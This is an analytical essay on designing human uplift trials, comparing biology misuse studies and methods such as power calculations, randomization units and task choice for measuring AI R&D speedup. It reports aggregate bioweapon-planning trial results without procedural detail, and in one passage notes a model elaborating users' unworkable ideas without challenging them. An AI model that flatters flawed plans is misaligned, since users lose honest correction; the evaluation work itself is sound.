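Active Site and Zhang's team both tested novices with models from mid-2025, so a difference in model generation can't explain much of the gap. Safeguards don't explain it either, because Zhang's participants gained more even though their models had safeguards, and about 90% of those with models gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory work depends on skills that text conveys badly, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both of their groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Models helped most clearly with keeping cells alive, which takes a lot of manual skill. The model group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials.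 A computer should be good at that, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Novices may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of the models weren't noticeably more successful at keeping cells alive, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to get help with what they were seeing. The model group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. A company that asked staff how much they missed a tool during a trial could get a similarly misleading answer.

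I think the form of the result matters more than whether the work is done by hand or on a computer. A benchmark question requires only an answer, which a model can write itself. In the laboratory, a person still has to act on the answer, and one failed step can undo the benefit of all the others. Only about 16% of Active Site's model group successfully assembled DNA, so no more than that share could have completed the core sequence, however much the models helped with the other steps.

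AI R&D resembles both situations. Much of the work is code, which a model can write and test without a person doing physical work. But a research project also has a series of steps, and the ones AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. A developer that measured only short coding tasks could therefore get a result like Zhang's and overestimate the effect on complete projects. Neither biology study gave the same people both kinds of task, so we can only guess how much of the gap comes from the form of the result.

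### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Developers' own trials have been much smaller than Active Site's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had reported trials of older models in 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials of this kind found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

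Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Its harder question, which requires trained biologists to test, is whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two such trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons or defence background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders used a rubric listing 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would consider the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

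| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

No group came close to 1.8, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

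I would trust the direction of that result more than its size. With groups of six and twelve, a trial has 80% power only for a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. A significant effect in a trial this small tends to be an overestimate, because a modest estimate would not have been significant. The results for the two older models are another reason for caution, because biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the earlier Opus 4.5. That could be due to chance or to the conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the others had three.

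Anthropic shows the control group's average only in a chart, and doesn't explain how it assigned people to groups or whether the graders knew which group each protocol came from. It ran the Opus 4.5 trial earlier, with a separate control group of 11, so differences between the two trials could affect any comparison between the models.

For AI R&D, the most interesting part of the design is the runs without a human. They scored as well as or better than at least half of the biologists who had the same model. There were only five such runs, but they raise the possibility that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone. An AI developer could include similar runs in its own trial to find out whether its researchers were getting all they could from a model or making its results worse.

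In the other trial, ten PhD-level biologists also had 16 hours to devise a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. External experts judged whether each plan was credible and how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and considered the results similar to those for earlier models. Some of the experts noticed that the model had developed users' unworkable ideas in detail without challenging them.

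Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. The graders had to judge from a finished plan how much worse it would have been without the model, and staff surveys are unreliable because they require the same kind of guess. Comparing newer models with earlier ones helps show whether the newer ones are more useful, but it can't show how much any of them adds to an internet search.

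Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, which meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts observed that the model helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One of them suggested an alternative explanation, that people may find it harder to notice errors outside their own field.

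Two months later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was still below its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings for the next version, encouraged Anthropic to run larger human evaluations and to develop new ones with third parties.

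### What makes experts harder to test

Active Site could fill its trial by advertising at universities and on social media. Virologists with the right experience are much scarcer, and a few days of their time costs far more. In a METR post, a member of the Active Site study team writes that expert trials will be substantially harder to run because of recruitment, because researchers have no settled definition of success for novel work, and because research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight.

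Expertise also changes what a trial should measure. The completion rate was a useful measure in Active Site's trial because most novices couldn't complete the tasks. If nearly all experts can complete a task unaided, AI will hardly change the completion rate, and its benefit will show up in how long they take or the quality of their work. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of literature review into a single session, but Anthropic's report doesn't include a timed comparison to check this.

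New work is harder to score. Anthropic could list 18 critical failures for the virology procedure because other scientists had already published a way to do it. The rubric measured how well people could reconstruct existing knowledge, but the threshold concerns weapons that don't exist yet. In the scenario trial, people could propose something new, but the graders had no known solution to compare it with. They might reject an unfamiliar idea that would work, or accept a well-written plan with a flaw that nobody had encountered.

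AI researchers can often test a new training method by running it and measuring whether it works, which biologists can't safely do with a new weapon. But a developer would still have to decide how to value a failed experiment that taught its researchers something important.

The threshold can also be unclear. Anthropic concedes that, read literally, its wording about significantly helping expert teams already applies to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make people more productive in general. It says it means a much larger change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert. OpenAI's High threshold for AI R&D similarly compares a model with a human assistant. Researchers could test either definition directly by adding a group that gets help from a person instead of a model. Anthropic's virology trial had no such group.

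### The biology trials compared

| Trial | Participants and time | Control condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, two unnamed models | 12 main teams of three; up to 80 hours per person | Internet | Plans scored 3.30 with models and 3.52 without; not significant |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 biologists and 50 students; up to 5 hours | Internet | Accuracy up 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students; not significant |
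| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Experts and novices | Internet | Below OpenAI's threshold for medium risk |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Teams of two; 6 hours | Internet | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, acquisition planning | Groups of 8 to 10; up to 2 days | Internet | Notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices; about 3 days per attempt | Internet | First attempt: 3 of 5 succeeded with the model, 1 of 5 without |
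| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; up to 156 hours | Internet | Core tasks: 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without; pooled ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; up to 13 hours per task | Internet | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Anthropic, virology protocol | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 in the control group; 16 hours | Internet | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview; significantly better than the control group |
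| Anthropic, catastrophic scenario | 10 biologists; up to 16 hours | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

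## Getting a precise answer from a small number of experts

Anthropic's virology trials compared groups of six to twelve people. Before recruiting anyone, a developer can work out which questions it can and cannot answer with groups that small.

### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Chance moves every trial's estimate away from the true value. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For a comparison of two groups, it depends on how much results vary within each group (the standard deviations, SD₁ and SD₂) and on the number of participants (n₁ and n₂):

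standard error = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many participants. The minimum detectable effect, at 80% power, follows directly:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above or below zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would produce an estimate too small to be significant, so the power would be only 50%. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of trials produce a significant estimate.

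In small trials, a multiplier of 2.8 is slightly too low because the standard deviations are estimated from little data. Correcting for this with the t-distribution raises the multiplier to about 2.9 for two groups of 20 and almost 3 for two groups of 10. In the proofreading example, the standard error was 6.7 minutes, so the trial could detect only savings of about 20 minutes or more.

Mouton and colleagues published every team's score in RAND's study, so anyone can check its precision. The standard deviation was 0.58 points among the four internet-only teams and 0.99 among the eight teams with a model. The difference between the two groups' mean scores therefore has a standard error of 0.46 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.25 to +0.80. With so few teams, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.1 times the standard error, or about 1.4 points.

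Mouton and colleagues' own estimates were more optimistic. An observed difference of one point would have been just significant, as they said, but the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams, but detecting it with 80% power would take more than 30 times as many, or about 400.

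OpenAI's GPT-4 study had 25 people in each group. Groups of that size can detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, since the average person with the model would have to outscore 79% of the people without it. The 0.8 figure does not include the disputed adjustment for the number of comparisons, which Walsh reported changed what counted as a significant result.

A stricter definition of significance always reduces a trial's power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level at 0.5% for novel causal claims, a tenth of the usual 5%. At that level, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.65, so a trial needs 70% more participants to detect the same effect. With OpenAI's groups of 25, the detectable difference would be almost 1.1 standard deviations.

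### How Active Site ended up with too little power

Active Site calculated its sample size in advance and still had too little power. Hong and colleagues based the calculation on pilot simulations of the three core tasks:

| Task | Internet only: expected | Internet only: observed | With models: expected | With models: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cells alive | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
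| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Active Site needed about 75 people in each group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power, using a one-sided test for gains, and it recruited that many. But the pilot overestimated success at two of the three tasks more than threefold, although it was almost exactly right about how many people would keep their cells alive without a model.

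Surveyed subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) came closer, predicting 12% for the control group and 27% for the model group. Even if they had been right, the trial's power would have been about 75%.

Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The expected success rates correspond to an odds ratio of 2.9. So even if models had helped as much in relative terms as Active Site hoped, the low base rate alone would have cut the power from 90% to roughly 70%.

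Most of the information in a comparison of success rates comes from the rarer outcome. At a success rate of 6.6%, Active Site would have had to recruit about 15 more people for each additional success. It would have needed over 300 people in each group for 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give people enough time to finish. The pilot should also reproduce the conditions of the main trial. If pilot participants get hints from staff, or have more experience than participants in the main trial, the pilot will overestimate the base rate.

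An AI developer that measures time instead of success avoids this problem, because every completed task yields a measurement. It still needs to know how much times vary, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 30% lower or 80% higher than an estimate from ten pilot tasks. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, the main trial might need half as many tasks as the pilot estimate implies, or more than three times as many. A company's records of how long past tasks took would also help estimate the variation.

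### METR's trial with sixteen programmers

The clearest example of a precise trial with few experts comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had been working on those projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

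The trial randomized tasks, so each programmer worked both with and without AI:

1. The programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours and had people split up longer ones.
2. For each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed.
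4. The programmer did the work, usually recording the screen, and submitted the code for the project's normal review. The time reported for each task included any changes that reviewers asked for.

When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR gave them subscriptions, basic training and occasional tips.

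They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a speedup of 0.84x.

None of the three groups that made forecasts expected this result. The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, economists 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, a speedup of 1.25x.

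Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Programmers overestimated AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They also knew their projects extremely well, while the AI tools performed poorly in large codebases and lacked unwritten context about them. The tools were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial, so some may have been willing to work more slowly if the work was easier.

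The screen recordings helped rule out simpler explanations. METR checked 54 recordings where AI was forbidden, and programmers used it in only 3 of them. They used it in about five-sixths of the recordings where it was allowed.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools are from early 2025 and METR (2026) thinks that AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026. The perception gap is more relevant to AI developers, because they still rely on staff surveys. It shows that experts can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it makes them faster or slower. But it comes from 16 people doing one kind of work, so developers can't use its size to correct their survey results.

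The programmers' forecasts were also useful because they gave a fair idea of which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The programmers were even partly right about where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

### Why sixteen people were enough to detect 2x

Becker and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of each task's time. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a drop from eight hours to four and a drop from two hours to one are both a drop of 0.69. Their model was:

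log(actual time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 otherwise. The number b measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast, and eᵇ expresses that effect as a ratio. In this trial b was about 0.17, so eᵇ was about 1.19, which is the 19% increase.

The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 for b. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.22, so METR could have detected a speedup of about 1.25x. A 2x speedup would be almost nine standard errors from zero, so METR would almost certainly have detected it.

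Suppose that twenty of the forty researchers in the hypothetical AI R&D trial do one task each with the new model, and the other twenty do one each without it. Assume also that the logarithms of their times have a standard deviation of 1, so a task one standard deviation slower than typical takes 2.7 times as long. The standard error is then 0.32, and the minimum detectable speedup is about 2.4x, or 2.5x with the small-sample correction. If the model doubled the researchers' speed, this trial would fail to detect the speedup more than 40% of the time.

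METR got a much more precise estimate with 16 people than this trial would with 40. Most of the difference comes from having 246 measurements instead of 40, which alone would reduce the standard error from 0.32 to 0.13. The rest comes from less variation, since the standard deviation of METR's log times was about 0.6 after adjusting for the forecasts, instead of the assumed 1.

The 246 tasks still came from only 16 programmers. METR's main confidence interval describes the effect on those 16. An analysis that also treated them as a sample from a larger population gave a somewhat wider interval.

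Results for subgroups were much more fragile. At first, only one programmer was recorded as having over 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that person appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had over 50 hours. Adding his tasks reduced the group's apparent gain to roughly zero.

### Assigning teams, people or tasks

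The unit of randomization therefore matters more than the number of volunteers. The table compares four ways to use the same forty researchers, assuming that the log time of any task or project has a standard deviation of 1 and that lasting differences between people, such as skill, account for a quarter of the variance.

| Unit of randomization | Work | Minimum detectable speedup |
|---|---|---|
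| Team of three | 13 teams, one project each | 5.5x |
| Person | One task each | 2.5x |
| Person | Four tasks each | 1.8x |
| Task | Four tasks each, two with the model and two without | 1.5x |

Giving each person four tasks helps less when the trial randomizes people than when it randomizes tasks, because a researcher who is slow on one task tends to be slow on the other three. Under these assumptions, the 160 tasks provide only as much information as 91 tasks by 91 different people. When the trial randomizes tasks, each researcher works in both conditions, so the lasting differences between people cancel out.

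A developer might still accept the loss of statistical power and randomize people rather than tasks. Researchers who know that each task has a 50% chance of being AI-free may leave out the tasks they least want to do without AI. They have less reason to be selective if one assignment covers all their work. But METR warns that randomizing people worsens another selection problem, because people unwilling to work without AI for the whole trial won't sign up.

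Teams are the right unit of randomization if colleagues strongly affect each other's results. Suppose one researcher uses the new model to write a faster data-loading program and shares it with her team. Her colleagues then finish their tasks faster, including those they do without the model, so the trial underestimates the model's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises choosing the unit according to how participants can influence each other.

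With only 13 teams, though, the developer could not detect a speedup smaller than 5.5x, even if team projects varied no more than individual tasks. It would do better to recruit volunteers from different teams and ask them not to share code from the trial until it ends.

### Baselines and stratification

METR's forecasts show how much precision a baseline measurement can add. A baseline is anything recorded before assignment that helps predict the outcome, such as a researcher's usual speed or the expected length of a task. Adjusting for a baseline that has a correlation of r with the outcome multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.6 reduces the standard error by 20%, the same reduction as running about 56% more tasks. Forecasting takes a few minutes, far less time than the extra tasks would.

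The timing of the forecast matters because a researcher who already knows that a task will be AI-free might give a longer estimate. Adjusting for that estimate would then remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups being compared. METR's random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, which programmers had forecast would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. A simple comparison of average times showed a 34% slowdown, but adjusting for the forecasts reduced it to 19%.

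Stratification, which means sorting people or tasks into similar groups and randomizing within each group, can prevent much of this imbalance. It adds precision only if the groups help predict the outcome. In RAND's study, every scenario had one team in each condition, and the scenarios account for about half of the variation in the 12 scores, though with so few teams they would account for about a quarter by chance alone. Active Site stratified by morning and afternoon sessions, but only to make sure everyone had laboratory space.

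METR tried a form of stratification for its first 25 tasks and gave it up because programmers' task lists were too short. Switching to plain coin flips lost little information, since a split of 136 to 110 is only about 1% less informative than an equal one. An AI developer could ask each researcher for two tasks of similar expected length and flip a coin to decide which one is done with the model. The flip should come only after the researcher has described both tasks, because someone who knew that the next task would be done without AI could pick an easy one.

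### When one task affects the next

Randomizing tasks can make a trial understate the speedup from AI, and the power calculation doesn't account for this. What a researcher does or learns during an AI-assisted task may help with a later AI-free one. Suppose the model cuts an eight-hour task to four hours, but code left over from earlier AI-assisted tasks reduces the AI-free ones to 7.2 hours. The trial will then measure a speedup of 1.8x instead of 2x.

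A developer can limit this carry-over by choosing tasks that don't build on each other and by keeping AI-written code out of later AI-free tasks. It should also randomize the order of the tasks. METR let programmers choose the order, and Becker and colleagues couldn't fully rule out that they did the AI-free tasks first, while they had more energy. With a random order, the developer can also check whether AI-free tasks go faster after tasks done with the model.

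Random order won't reveal slower changes. Becker and colleagues point out that people who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. Their speedup would then grow even if the AI stayed the same, because they had become slower without it. Researchers who have used AI all day for years may have gotten worse at working without it before the trial starts.

### Is bias a bigger problem than sample size?

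METR's early trial could detect a 1.25x effect with 16 people, and a frontier developer employs far more researchers than that. This suggests that bias is a bigger problem for AI R&D trials than small sample size. Bias here means errors that push results in one direction however large the sample is.

The early trial doesn't settle the question. METR checked how much its result depended on choices and accidents. Extreme assumptions about missing review times gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%, and leaving out the programmers who hadn't finished all their AI-free tasks gave a slowdown of 42%. These figures span about the same range as the confidence interval, so the problems METR could check for mattered about as much as chance.

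METR's later trial provides better evidence. It included more than 800 tasks, but METR considers its estimate unreliable because people avoided entering tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and found that AI reduced time by 6% overall. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped those more.

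A 20% reduction is a speedup of only 1.25x, so an adjustment of that size wouldn't turn a negligible speedup into 2x. But TFD could estimate the missing effects only from tasks that people did enter, and the tasks they didn't enter may be quite different.

For example, suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 1.5x faster and the other half 3x faster, so that 12 hours of work takes six. Her true speedup is 2x, but if she leaves all the tasks of the second kind out of the trial, it will measure 1.5x. Adding more researchers who make the same choice will narrow the confidence interval around 1.5x and make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

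So the claim holds for a developer that randomizes many short tasks and wants to detect a large speedup. It doesn't hold for the biology trials, most of which were too small to detect anything but large effects, and it wouldn't hold for an AI R&D trial that randomized teams or long projects. Sample size also becomes the main limit again when the developer needs to distinguish between similar speedups. It would need more than 1,000 tasks to tell a true speedup of 1.8x from 2x with 80% power, even if the tasks varied as little as METR's.

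### The design for the forty researchers

The task is the best unit of randomization for the hypothetical trial. Each of the forty researchers describes four tasks, forecasts how long they will take and sorts them into two pairs of similar length. A coin flip then assigns one task in each pair to the new model. This gives 80 tasks in each condition, 160 in total, which the researchers do in random order.

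The table's figure of 1.5x is somewhat optimistic for this design. Some researchers won't finish all their tasks. In METR's trial, programmers dropped or failed to complete about 13% of their assigned tasks, and the same loss here would leave about 139 tasks. The speedup will also differ from person to person. If the average is 2x, perhaps two thirds of researchers will have a speedup between 1.2x and 3.3x, so the average for the forty people in the trial may differ from the average for the company's whole staff.

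With both allowances, the standard error is 0.17 and the minimum detectable speedup is about 1.6x. If the trial measures a 2x speedup, the 95% confidence interval will run from 1.4x to 2.8x. The forecasts should narrow the interval somewhat, but nobody knows how well researchers can predict how long research tasks will take.

If a task takes eight hours without the model and four with it, the 80 tasks done without the model will take about 320 extra hours of researchers' time. Doubling the number of tasks per person would double those extra hours and narrow the interval only to about 1.5x to 2.6x, because more tasks from the same forty people would not reduce the uncertainty about how the rest of the staff differ from them. Recruiting more researchers would help more, if the developer can find them.

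## Choosing tasks and outcomes that stand in for real research

Each of the forty researchers' 160 tasks would take about a day, but the developer wants to know about research that takes months. A precise estimate from the tasks is useful only if the tasks resemble that research. Experimenters in biology face the same problem, and their trials measured outcomes at very different stages between a written answer and a working weapon.

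### From a written answer to a finished workflow

In biology, the easiest proxy to grade is a written answer to a question. A complete plan is closer to the real work, a successful laboratory step is closer still, and a whole workflow completed from start to finish would be the closest. None of the trials described so far measured a whole workflow. Even Active Site deliberately used separate core tasks that didn't fit together into one.

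| Trial | What participants produced | What the result couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Answers about five separate stages | Whether anyone could combine such answers into a workable plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers and code for benchmark problems | Whether novices could act on a right answer |
| Mouton and colleagues; Meta; Anthropic, acquisition planning | Written plans | Whether anyone could carry the plans out |
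| Anthropic, virology protocol | A protocol for a published procedure | Whether biologists could make it work, or design a new one |
| Anthropic, catastrophic scenario | A new scenario | How good the scenarios would have been without the model |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One short laboratory procedure | Whether novices could manage longer or harder ones |
| Hong and colleagues | Five separate laboratory tasks | Whether novices could join the steps into one workflow |

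AI R&D has a similar chain. A coding task might be to fix the program that loads training data. An experiment uses such code to test whether a change to the training method helps. A project runs dozens of experiments over several months. Research progress means a company can train better models with the same resources.

A gain in one of these may not carry over to another. Code can run without errors but implement the wrong experiment, and a sound experiment can test an idea that wasn't worth testing. Results from small experiments also may not hold in large ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two model architectures in which the newer one was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger, so a researcher who tested only at the small scale would have badly underestimated it.

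### Hard tasks, long answers and untested routes

Tasks that almost everyone fails make the effect of AI hard to detect. If a model doubles people's chance of success from 30% to 60%, a trial needs about 40 people in each group for 80% power. If it doubles the chance from 2% to 4%, the trial needs more than 1,100 in each group. Success was nearly this rare on Active Site's combined outcome, and in Anthropic's virology trial if success meant a complete protocol.

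An AI developer would create the same problem by asking whether each researcher found a major improvement to the training method within a week. The developer should instead choose tasks that most researchers can finish without the new model, and measure how long researchers take to finish them.

When a task has to be hard, measuring intermediate steps recovers some of the lost information, as it did for Active Site. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, some of whom recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason. In an AI experiment, the milestones could be reproducing the existing result, getting the new code to run, obtaining a first valid measurement and completing the analysis. Recording when participants reach each milestone would also show where the model helps.

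Milestones have to be steps that every reasonable approach requires, or a researcher who finds a shortcut will seem to have made no progress. Trials should still measure the final outcome, because getting code to run is probably the milestone that a coding model speeds up most, and code that runs may still be wrong.

Longer answers can also score higher without being better. This may have happened in OpenAI's GPT-4 study and in a field experiment that compared ways of working with AI among 388 employees of a retailer. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) lists length-sensitive grading among the reasons the field experiment's results are hard to interpret.

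Code has this problem too, because a model can write twice as many lines for the same function. Graders can set a page limit for written results and test what code does, giving no credit for its length. They also need to know what counts as finished. In METR's late-2025 trial, some programmers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. If people use the time AI saves to write better tests, comparing only hours will understate the benefit.

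Finally, an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one path to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on paths that nobody studied. This matters especially for weapons, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Research progress depends on many kinds of work at once, so a developer needs to know the typical effect across all of them. A trial of only coding tasks wouldn't show whether the model helps people choose ideas, design experiments or interpret results. Researchers can also switch to approaches that the model has made easier, and a trial that prescribes a method wouldn't capture this.

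### Fixed tasks, chosen tasks and whole projects

An AI developer can give everyone the same tasks, let researchers bring their own or follow complete projects.

| | Fixed tasks | Researchers' own tasks | Whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low: clear goals and little background | High, but only for separable pieces of work | Highest |
| Comparability | High: different people can do the same task in each condition | Moderate: forecasts adjust for some differences | Low: nearly every project is unique |
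| Duration | Minutes to about a day | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
| Grading | Often automatic | Normal review, plus a blinded grader | Expert judgement, sometimes long afterwards |

Fixed tasks tend to be tidier than real work. METR maintains a suite of such tasks for testing AI systems and rates each on 16 features that make work messy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. METR acknowledges that the tasks also differ from real work in having automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

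The choice of task may help explain why two software trials had opposite results. In one, programmers hired online all wrote the same small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. In METR's first trial, programmers working on their own projects were slower with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the difference to task complexity. It argues that bounded tasks measure what a tool can do when little context is needed, while field trials include the effort of checking the tool's work and fitting it into a project. That is plausible, but the trials also used different tools and people with different experience, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the tasks.

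Fixed tasks would probably exaggerate the speedup for frontier AI researchers. A researcher who has worked on one training system for years knows things about it that a model doesn't. On an unfamiliar task she loses that advantage, and the model may fill gaps in her knowledge that she wouldn't have in her own job.

Studies that use researchers' own tasks still draw on that knowledge, but they are smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives METR's study of 16 programmers as one example. Another is a study of 19 people in which AI resolved only about half of their real tasks. Participants may also withhold the tasks they most want AI for.

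Studying whole projects means research doesn't have to be divided into separate tasks, and it captures the decision to drop a bad idea. But the model being evaluated may be replaced before a six-month project ends, and forty researchers don't run enough projects for a precise comparison. Researchers' own tasks are the best compromise, as long as the developer separately finds out how those tasks fit into projects.

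### When AI changes what people work on

Speed and value, which METR's survey asked about separately, come apart when researchers use AI for tasks that used to be too much trouble. METR defines two measures of time saved:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

The old tasks are those people would choose without AI, and the new tasks are those they choose once they have it.

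Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and each experiment takes her eight hours, so she runs five a week. With the model, an experiment takes five hours. The model can also build a viewer for browsing a dataset in one hour, which would have taken her 16 hours. She can use five viewers, each worth about 0.3 of an experiment to her. She now spends five hours on viewers and the other 35 on seven experiments.

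Her uplift on old tasks is 1.6x, because five experiments that used to take 40 hours now take 25. Her uplift on new tasks is 3.4x, because the seven experiments and five viewers she now finishes in 40 hours would have taken 136 hours without the model. But the value of her output has risen 1.7x, from five experiments' worth to 8.5.

METR (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the uplift in value always lies between the other two measures. With AI, the researcher could have kept to her old tasks, so she changes her mix only if the new one is worth more to her. That makes the uplift on old tasks a lower bound. Without AI, she wouldn't have spent 80 hours building viewers, because she could have produced the same value with 8.5 experiments in 68 hours. The uplift on new tasks is therefore an upper bound.

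The argument assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and that AI makes no task slower. If researchers build viewers because it's fun, the value they produce could rise by less than 1.6x.

This kind of substitution can be large. In a study of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on real productivity gains. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and judged that 3.5 of them wouldn't have happened without AI. Those pieces accounted for about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. This is a tiny sample from one person, but it suggests that a speedup could be real for each task and still be a poor measure of value.

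A randomized trial doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the result depends on who chose the tasks and when. METR (2026) thinks the tasks in its two trials probably fell between what programmers would have chosen without AI and what they would have chosen with it. A speedup measured on such tasks could be higher or lower than the gain in value.

### Speeding up half of the work

Even if nobody changes tasks, a large speedup on part of the work gives a much smaller one overall. If a share f of the original working time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

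overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The coding then takes 48 minutes, but the other work still takes four hours, so the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.67x. Doubling the coding speedup to 10x would raise the overall speedup only to 1.82x, and even instant coding would give no more than 2x. To reach 2x overall with a 5x speedup, AI would have to speed up tasks that made up 62.5% of the original working time.

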